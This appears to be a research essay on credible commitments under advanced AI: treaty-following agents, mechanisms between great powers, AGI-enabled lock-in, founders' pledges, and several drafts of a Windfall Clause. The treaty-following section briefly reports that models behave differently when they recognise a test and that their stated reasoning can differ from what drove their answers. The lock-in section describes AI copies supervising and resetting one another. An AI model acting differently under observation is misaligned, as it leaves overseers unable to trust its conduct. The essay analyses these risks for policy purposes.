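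Law-following agents would have prevented the secret cheques, but they can only enforce promises that have legal force. They would not have stopped Anthropic from rewriting its own safety policy. A government that controls its legislature could also replace a law that restricted it, and its agents would follow the new one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may permit actions that become harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Customers may not demand law-following agents either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that, contrary to an old prediction, society has not rejected autonomous agents for lack of a credible way to make them safe.

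### Mechanisms for states

Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways AI systems could make their promises believable to one another. They could deal with each other repeatedly and punish breaches, set up devices that act automatically, or delegate to an agent with different aims. They could also become transparent enough for others to read their intentions, build a central authority, or rely on networks of partial trust. Leskelä finds serious weaknesses in all of these. Forethought's four proposals for great powers mostly fall into the same categories.

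| Mechanism | Type of device | What each side must be able to observe | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth | Repeated dealings and punishment | The other side's resources and capabilities | One secret breach is decisive |
| AI systems that bind their builder | Automatic devices, delegation and transparency | What the systems will actually do | A hidden override, or other systems that aren't bound |
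| Joint enforcer | Central authority | How it works and who can give it orders | One side captures it |
| Merged institutions | Closest to a central authority | Whether either side keeps a duplicate | One side learns to manage alone |

#### Balanced growth

Two states could agree to grow in proportion, each retaliating if the other grows too fast. Suppose each gets 10 units a year while the deal holds. A state that cheats gets 30 in the first year, but retaliation then leaves it with 5 a year, so it gains 20 once and loses 5 in every later year. It will keep the deal only if it values each year at least 80% as much as the year before, after allowing for the chance that the deal would have ended anyway. If the most it can get by cheating is 12, that threshold falls to about 29%. Growing in small steps makes cooperation much easier because it limits how much a state can gain by cheating.

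But if one breach can be decisive, no amount of patience is enough to make the parties keep their promise, because the victim can no longer retaliate. Forethought notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that both sides stayed vulnerable. AI powers might likewise keep their own AI systems vulnerable to being disabled by the others, an idea that Hendrycks and colleagues developed in 2025 as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

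Each side also has to see what the other is doing. Nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspections, but the technologies that would let one state break away with AI may be easier to build in secret. Fast growth also makes inspection harder. If a state's computing power doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as large when inspectors returned a year later. Inspections take time to negotiate, too. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the START treaty on nuclear arms followed nine years of intermittent talks.

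Leskelä observes that when stakes rise over time, even an actor that intends to cheat later has a reason to be honest while the stakes are low. Even a good record, such as ten years of small payments, would therefore be weak evidence that a state will share power once it could keep everything.

#### AI systems that bind their builder

Each side could instead hand some decisions to AI systems that enforce the deal, even against the government that built them. Forethought suggests that these systems could retaliate if the other side broke the deal, or damage their own country's assets if its government did.

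The Soviet Union built a crude automatic enforcement system, known as Dead Hand, to ensure nuclear retaliation with little human involvement. Leskelä points out that the Soviet government apparently told outsiders little about the system, which made it a poor deterrent. Automatic nuclear systems have also mistaken unusual weather for an attack. If an enforcement system has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39%. That risk is tolerable if the system responds by withholding a payment until someone investigates, but not if it destroys a power grid.

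*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a gentler approach, in which a state's AI agents would obey its orders unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for terms that might apply, consider plausible readings, consult any rulings by the treaty's tribunal, and refuse if a breach was too likely. This could reassure weaker states, which fear that a leading state, once far ahead, will break its promise to share the benefits of AI. It could also reduce the need for inspections that expose military secrets.

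AI systems are already fairly good at this kind of legal work. AI-written briefs entered anonymously in a 2025 international law competition earned average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation. A more serious concern is whether the agents would stay loyal to the treaty. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and the reasoning they write down may not be what produced their answer. In one set of experiments, models correctly described how to identify customary international law, then used a different method. A clever agent might also conclude that the treaty binds only states, so the treaty should name the agents it covers.

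The agents can't stop what a state does without them, and a government could run other agents that had never seen the treaty. Other states would quickly notice a missed payment, but they might struggle to trace a cyberattack to a particular country's agents, and banned AI research inside a government network could go unnoticed for much longer. Inspectors might not need to read every order a government gave, but they would still have to find its large computers and check what was running on them. The agents are therefore more useful for enforcing promises to transfer money or technology than promises not to do something in secret.

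#### A joint enforcer and merged institutions

The United States and China could also build an impartial military force together, controlled by AI systems committed to the terms of their deal. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to be credible would also have been worth capturing. But Forethought thinks jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

The enforcer would need to be almost completely independent of both countries. Suppose each country has 100 units of military strength and the enforcer has 50. If one country attacks, the other and the enforcer together outmatch it by 150 to 100, so the enforcer doesn't have to be stronger than either country. But if one country has secretly gained control of the enforcer, that country has the 150, and it can defeat the other with the force that was meant to protect it.

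Leskelä considers a less dangerous central authority that would only verify whether other AI systems meant to keep their promises. It would probably need far more computing power than the systems it examined, and might use more resources than the deals it made possible were worth. Networks of trust need fewer resources. If two rivals each trust a third country's inspectors, they can make a deal through that country. But trust weakens along a chain. If each of three links is 90% reliable, the whole chain is only about 73% reliable.

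Merging means giving up the ability to act alone. Early members of the European Union gradually combined functions such as trade policy and competition regulation, partly to make war between them harder to imagine. Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. Each would have to check that the other wasn't building a duplicate, and transformative AI could make this harder by letting one country replace its partner's factories and experts. A member can also leave, as Britain left the European Union after decades of integration, though leaving was costly.

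Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because states could combine several mechanisms. Balanced growth with treaty-following agents looks like the most promising combination, since inspections could catch AI systems that weren't bound to follow the treaty while breaches were still small. It would have to begin while both sides could still retaliate.

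### Contracts over income that doesn't exist yet

Individuals can usually rely on courts to enforce a deal, but a court can't easily enforce one over wealth that neither party owns yet. How serious this problem is depends on how people come to own the new resources, such as the rights to sunlight or distant stars that Forethought considers.

If governments auction the resources, people can stake money they already have. Two people could each give $1,000 to a third party to hold in escrow until the outcome is known. The winner could then bid with $2,000. Before the first American spectrum auction, a company hoping to enter the mobile phone market could have made a similar bet with an established company that the auction would go ahead.

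Escrow is much less useful if the government later gives every citizen an equal share of "star credits". Someone with savings of $100,000 might receive credits worth $10 million, so staking everything they own today would commit only about 1% of their later wealth. To make a larger deal, they would have to promise part of the credits before knowing whether anyone would issue them, and common-law courts generally won't enforce that kind of promise. Even after the government had confirmed the payments, laws that protect people from signing away guaranteed income might block the deal.

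The resources might also belong to everyone collectively, with no right to sell a share. People could then trade only their influence over how the resources are used. Most democracies ban selling votes, but American law effectively allows two voters to swap votes, and legislators routinely support each other's bills. Forethought knows of no precedent for a swap that depends on an uncertain future event, but guesses the law would allow one.

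### How binding founders' pledges are

Founders of AI companies already own shares that could become far more valuable, so they could make binding promises today. Most of the promises they have announced aren't binding. Anthropic's cofounders, for example, can still revoke their $112 billion pledge. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) reports that staff have also committed shares.

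Sam Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024. Signers promise to give away most of their wealth, but the pledge is a moral commitment that no court enforces. They also choose their own terms. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins the ranks of Warren Buffett* (Pollard, 2024) mentions another new signer, a 94-year-old retired investor, who plans to give away 90% during his lifetime. Bloomberg put Altman's fortune at $2 billion that March, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Husband Among New Giving Pledge Signers*. Altman has said that he owns no equity in OpenAI, and the estimate reflected his other investments. His pledge therefore covered little of the wealth that OpenAI might create.

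These pledges are enforced mostly by the opinion of other rich people, which can change. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) reported in March that Thiel's campaign might be working. If enough signers leave, the next one to leave will face less disapproval.

A founder who wanted to be bound could give shares to a charitable trust now. The trust would own any later rise in their value, so nobody would need to enforce a promise about future income. The founder could keep voting control by giving non-voting shares. If the trust's purpose later became impossible, a court could redirect the money, as it did with Francis Jackson's gift. The founder would lose the power to reclaim the money, which the current pledges preserve.

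### When enforcement works too well

The technology that could make a great power keep a promise could also prevent anyone from correcting that promise. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that anyone will build them.

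The argument starts with how an institution could remember its goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new problems. An institution with AGI could instead store whole artificial minds that understood its goals in detail, and ask them. It could protect these minds from damage by keeping many copies in different places and correcting any that differed from the majority.

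The institution would also need loyal staff. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they age and die. AI systems could do the work instead, if developers learned how to give them the intended goals. The institution could regularly reset them to a version it had tested, and have unchanged copies supervise the copies that had learned more.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it, but an institution that dominated the world would have no foreign rivals. It could use AI systems to replace soldiers, who might mutiny, and to watch everyone else. In 2022, renting enough processors to roughly match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so using that much computing power to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. If prices fell as fast as they have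 in the past, that would drop to between $300 and $15,000 within a decade.

In *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky described the treatment of lock-in in his own case for the importance of this century as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later made a fuller case, but several steps remain uncertain. Nobody yet knows how to give AI systems goals reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue there that an institution without competitors could use slow, expensive methods, and that failure would more likely leave misaligned AI in charge than return the world to normal politics. Copies of the same system may also share a flaw, as with a panel of AI arbiters, and a majority vote would not correct the resulting errors.

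The hardest problem for such an institution is learning. AI systems have to learn in order to act competently, but new knowledge may change the concepts that define their goals. Finnveden and colleagues cite de Blanc's work on this. Among other remedies, they propose showing an original copy of the AI a summary of what a better-informed copy now wants. If the original is confident that the newer view breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats the change as drift. It could even forbid the lines of thought that led to the newer view and stop philosophical progress altogether.

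That test would also reject many justified exits. Suppose two states agree to divide all AI systems between them as property, and build an enforcer that can't be corrupted. Later, people come to believe that some of those systems have interests of their own. The original copy of the enforcer, trained to protect the division, could well treat freeing them as a breach. Even if both governments wanted to free the systems, the enforcer would stop them unless its design let the governments change the terms together.

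Weak enforcement has limited the damage from past mistakes. If an unjust term does one unit of harm a year, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone corrects it or the agreement collapses, it will last 50 years on average and do 50 units of harm. If an enforcer cuts that chance to one in a million, the average harm is a million units. Durability is valuable if the term is good, but the drafters can't be sure which terms are good.

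The parties need to build in a way to revise the promise before they switch the enforcer on, because afterwards the enforcer will treat any unauthorised change as an attack. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For two states, the enforcer could protect each side's vote and a minimum share of resources, and accept any other change that both approved. It would also have to protect voters from threats and manipulation, or the stronger side could force the other to consent.

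Finnveden and colleagues also note that founders can plan for an institution to last only a few decades at first, then gradually make it more stable. That would give the founders time to find mistakes, but a state about to pull ahead may not agree to stronger enforcement later. The minimum share and the votes should therefore have full protection from the start, while the other terms could become harder to change only after both sides have tried them.

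## One profit-sharing promise drafted in five ways

A promise to share AI profits is useful for comparing these designs because researchers have already worked out much of the detail. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if they earn more than any company ever has. The amount depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

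| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

These rates are only illustrative. O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profit above 1% of world output, and they found no company that had ever earned one. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output.

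Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

The promise costs little if a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing this amount every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the cost of signing at about $650 million. By the same method, signing would cost about $1.4 trillion for a company with a 50% chance of owing the same amount every year, starting in five years. Companies are therefore much more likely to sign before any of them can foresee a windfall.

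### Why companies might sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies racing to build transformative AI. In the model, safety precautions slow a company down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Under the clause, part of the winner's profit goes to causes that the losers also value. This makes losing less bad, so companies have less reason to cut precautions in order to win.

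For example, suppose two companies each think that the other's victory would be half as bad as a disaster, and value a donated dollar at 80 cents. If the leader is only slightly ahead, its precautions might give a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. In the model, that chance rises to 72% if both companies have pledged half of the winnings. Although a safe victory is worth 0.9 to a winner that gives half away, compared with 1 to a winner that keeps everything, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65. Its rival's rises from 0.2 to 0.47.

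In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one to give money away. Companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead, although the leader would want to weaken it. They conclude that the promise is credible.

This shows only that companies would seldom leave during the race. Even then, a company far enough ahead to win with full precautions is better off without the clause. Once any company has won safely, it gets 1 if it keeps everything and 0.9 if it pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings, but their model doesn't include the choice to refuse payment.

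### Loopholes and weak remedies

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made a related criticism in 2020, in a text later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argued that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. The clause's drafters might have had $10 million, so it would have to withstand an attack with a million times the funding that went into writing it.

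Leike said he had made these numbers up, and $10 trillion is too high for the illustrative schedule. With world output at $268 trillion, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, so escaping the payment can't be worth more than that. That is still about 170,000 times the drafting budget. In the most lopsided real case Leike discusses, McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel and outspent them by less than a thousand to one. Extra spending on lawyers probably brings diminishing returns, but a company that rich could also try to change the law.

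A company might not need a loophole to escape its promise. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that in England, breaking the contract may cost less than keeping it. Suppose that before there is any windfall, the company sells its most promising AI technology to a firm that hasn't signed. A judge who thinks a windfall far-fetched may award the recipients almost nothing for losing their share. Courts also usually won't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith.

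O'Keefe and colleagues argued that such a sale wouldn't be worthwhile, because the price would count as profit under the clause. That is right if the buyer pays full value, but the seller's shareholders might also own the buyer and set a low price. The remedies analysis suggests having experts value the recipients' loss, though the company would press for experts who doubt that AI will produce a windfall. It also suggests promising shares, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the recipients can't buy elsewhere.

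*England & Wales & Windfalls* points out another risk, which it considers unlikely. If companies loudly encouraged one another to sign, British regulators might treat this as restricting competition, which would void the contracts. This would be a particular problem for a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs.

O'Keefe and colleagues raise other objections themselves. Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed, which would handicap the more public-spirited ones. Companies that sign would also share money without sharing control of the AI that earns it. O'Keefe and colleagues were "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause.

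### What companies have adopted

No AI company appears to have adopted a Windfall Clause. In late 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* still described it as a proposal and outlined a worldwide fund that could receive the money. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had not decided how their own plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

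Anthropic's public benefit fund is the closest equivalent. Canelakes valued its shares at about $74 billion on 23 November. The board's optional additions would reportedly start at about $124.50 a share, compared with a listing price of $83. The company owns the fund and has set no date for payouts. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the board, while the cofounders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Being a potential recipient of the money does not give anyone a vote.

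### Five drafts

Suppose an AI company makes a contract with a council that represents workers who have lost their jobs to AI. The company promises to pay these workers the amounts in the windfall schedule. The two sides could write the promise in any of these ways, and a court will enforce what they write.

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Each year the company will pay the amount in the schedule to the workers, in equal shares. Nobody may change these terms. |
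| Ontology-conditioned | The company will pay as under the fixed rule. The aim is to give the workers a share of what it gains from AI. If a term stops fitting the world, a court will replace it with the closest one that serves this aim. |
| Sunset | The company will pay as under the fixed rule for ten years from its first windfall. The promise then ends unless the company and the council renew it. |
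| Procedural | Each year a panel will decide how much the company must pay, and to whom, for a fair sharing of its gains from AI. The company and the council will each choose one member, and an outside body will choose the chair. |
| Entrenched | The company will pay as under the fixed rule, but seven of nine trustees may change any term. The company, the council and an outside body will choose three trustees each. |

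Four things might then happen. The company might use its AI systems for its own projects instead of selling their services, gaining enormous resources but reporting almost no profit. People might find strong evidence that AI systems have interests and deserve part of the money. The payments might push up rents so much that the workers' neighbours lose their homes. Or the company might learn nothing new and want to keep the money. The terms should stay as they are only in this last case.

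| Version | Profit no longer measures gains | AI systems deserve a share | Payments do harm | Company wants the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Payments almost stop | Workers keep everything | Harm continues | Holds, unless the company avoids making a profit |
| Ontology-conditioned | Adapts | Workers keep everything | Harm continues | Mostly holds |
| Sunset | Payments almost stop | No change for ten years | Harm continues for ten years | Company leaves after ten years |
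| Procedural | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts | Holds, unless the company captures the panel |
| Entrenched | Company's trustees block a correction | Workers' trustees block a correction | Probably adapts | Holds, unless the company avoids making a profit |

A company can keep the money without breaking the fixed rule, even though that rule looks the firmest. In the 2060 example, a company that keeps its reported profit below $268 billion owes nothing, however much computing power it has accumulated. The rule can't adapt when profit becomes a poor measure, so it also can't stop the company from making profit a poor measure on purpose.

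The ontology-conditioned version does adapt to that, but it does nothing for AI systems, even though discovering that they have interests would change people's view of the world far more. "Workers who have lost their jobs to AI" would still mean the same thing, so a court would have nothing to translate. Rising rents wouldn't trigger a change either, because the terms would still fit the world and the workers would still be getting the share that the promise aims to give them.

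Under the sunset clause, the company can let the promise lapse after ten years for any reason, or demand easier terms for continuing it. If the payments are doing harm, letting the promise expire ends the harm but leaves the workers with nothing. If profit no longer measures the company's gains, the company has no reason to agree to a better measure.

The procedural version specifies the least in advance and does best when there is something to learn, because the panel can consider any new fact or argument. But the company already chooses one of the three members, so it needs to win over only the chair. With $488 billion a year at stake, 1% of one year's payment would give the company almost $5 billion to spend on influencing the outside body.

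The entrenched version has an amendment rule but fails to correct two of the three mistakes, because any three trustees can block a change. The company's trustees will block a measure that makes the company pay more, and the workers' trustees will refuse to share the money with AI systems. The harmful payments are easier to fix, because the trustees could spend the same amount on building homes, which would still help the workers. An amendment rule that gives both sides a veto works best on mistakes that neither side profits from.

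### A combined draft

A better draft would separate the question of how much money leaves the company from the question of where it goes. If new knowledge can redirect the money but not return it to the company, the company has much less reason to invent a discovery. The contract might read:

1. On signing, the company will give 5% of its shares to an independent trust. Nobody may return them to the company.
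2. Each year the company will also pay the trust the amount in the windfall schedule.
3. The purpose is to give people who lose work to AI a share of whatever the company gains from it, in any form, without harming others.
4. If outside auditors find for two years in a row that profit is less than half of the growth in the resources the company controls, a panel will choose a better measure. Until then the company will pay at least its average for the three years before the problem began.
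5. An outside body will choose the panel. The panel may move money from a harmful use to another that helps the same people, but may not return any to the company.
6. Any other change needs the consent of both the company and the workers' council.

The fixed core is small, so a mistake about its size would do limited damage. It consists of shares because a share is a claim on everything the company owns, including computing power that it never turns into profit. The company could still move its assets elsewhere. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends adding duties of good faith and banning specific ways of avoiding payment. For example, the contract could require the company to warn the council before it transfers important technology.

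The schedule also allows practice with small payments. In the 2060 example, a company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe about $7 billion, so the trust and the panel could find faults in their procedures before handling $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues included small early payments partly for this reason. They also suggest letting an independent body decide whether a well-designed global tax should replace the clause. In this draft, the replacement would need the council's consent, so the company couldn't escape the clause by lobbying for a token tax.

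Suppose the company reports a profit of $200 billion while its resources grow by $5 trillion. Once the auditors find this, the panel can apply the schedule to the $5 trillion and restore the payment of $488 billion. If the payments push up rents, the panel can spend the money on new homes instead. A company that simply wants to keep the money gains nothing by exaggerating the harm, and the council can refuse to release the company from its promise. The company still has to pay as long as a court can make it.

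This draft still fails if people discover that AI systems deserve a share. If 100 million workers divide $488 billion, each gets about $4,900 a year. Giving half to AI systems would cost each worker about $2,400, which gives the workers a selfish reason to reject the claim, so the council would probably refuse however good the evidence was. But removing the council's veto could be worse. The company may own the AI systems, and it would then have a selfish reason to support their claim, because money paid to them could end up back with the company.

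The parties could reduce the problem by leaving a tenth of each payment unassigned and letting the panel award it to claimants nobody recognised at signing. In this example, that would be about $49 billion a year, which the trust would have to manage for the AI systems independently of their owner. A tenth would be far too little if the AI systems deserved half, but the panel could award it without the workers' consent because the workers would never have had a right to it.

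### If the promiser is a state or an individual

A state doesn't earn a profit, so it would have to promise a share of something that inspectors can measure, such as computing power or electricity. No court could force a dominant state to keep its promise, so it should hand over the fixed core at the start, perhaps as chips and power stations on the other state's territory. It should transfer the rest in small steps while both sides can still retaliate. Each government could have a veto over amendments. Because the deal would also affect people who had no say in it, the governments should make few terms permanent and reserve part of the resources for other countries.

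An individual can make a much larger part of the promise permanent, because the money is their own and courts can enforce the gift. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, an influential summary of American law treats a pledge to a charity as binding even if nobody has relied on it, though California and New York require the charity or someone else to have acted on the pledge. Anthropic's cofounders can still revoke their pledges. They may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell all their shares, as Canelakes notes, but they could sign a binding promise now to transfer the shares later. Gifts of shares don't depend on a definition of profit, so the donor's main worry is choosing the wrong cause. The donor could let independent trustees change the cause, keeping the right to advise them but not to take the money back.
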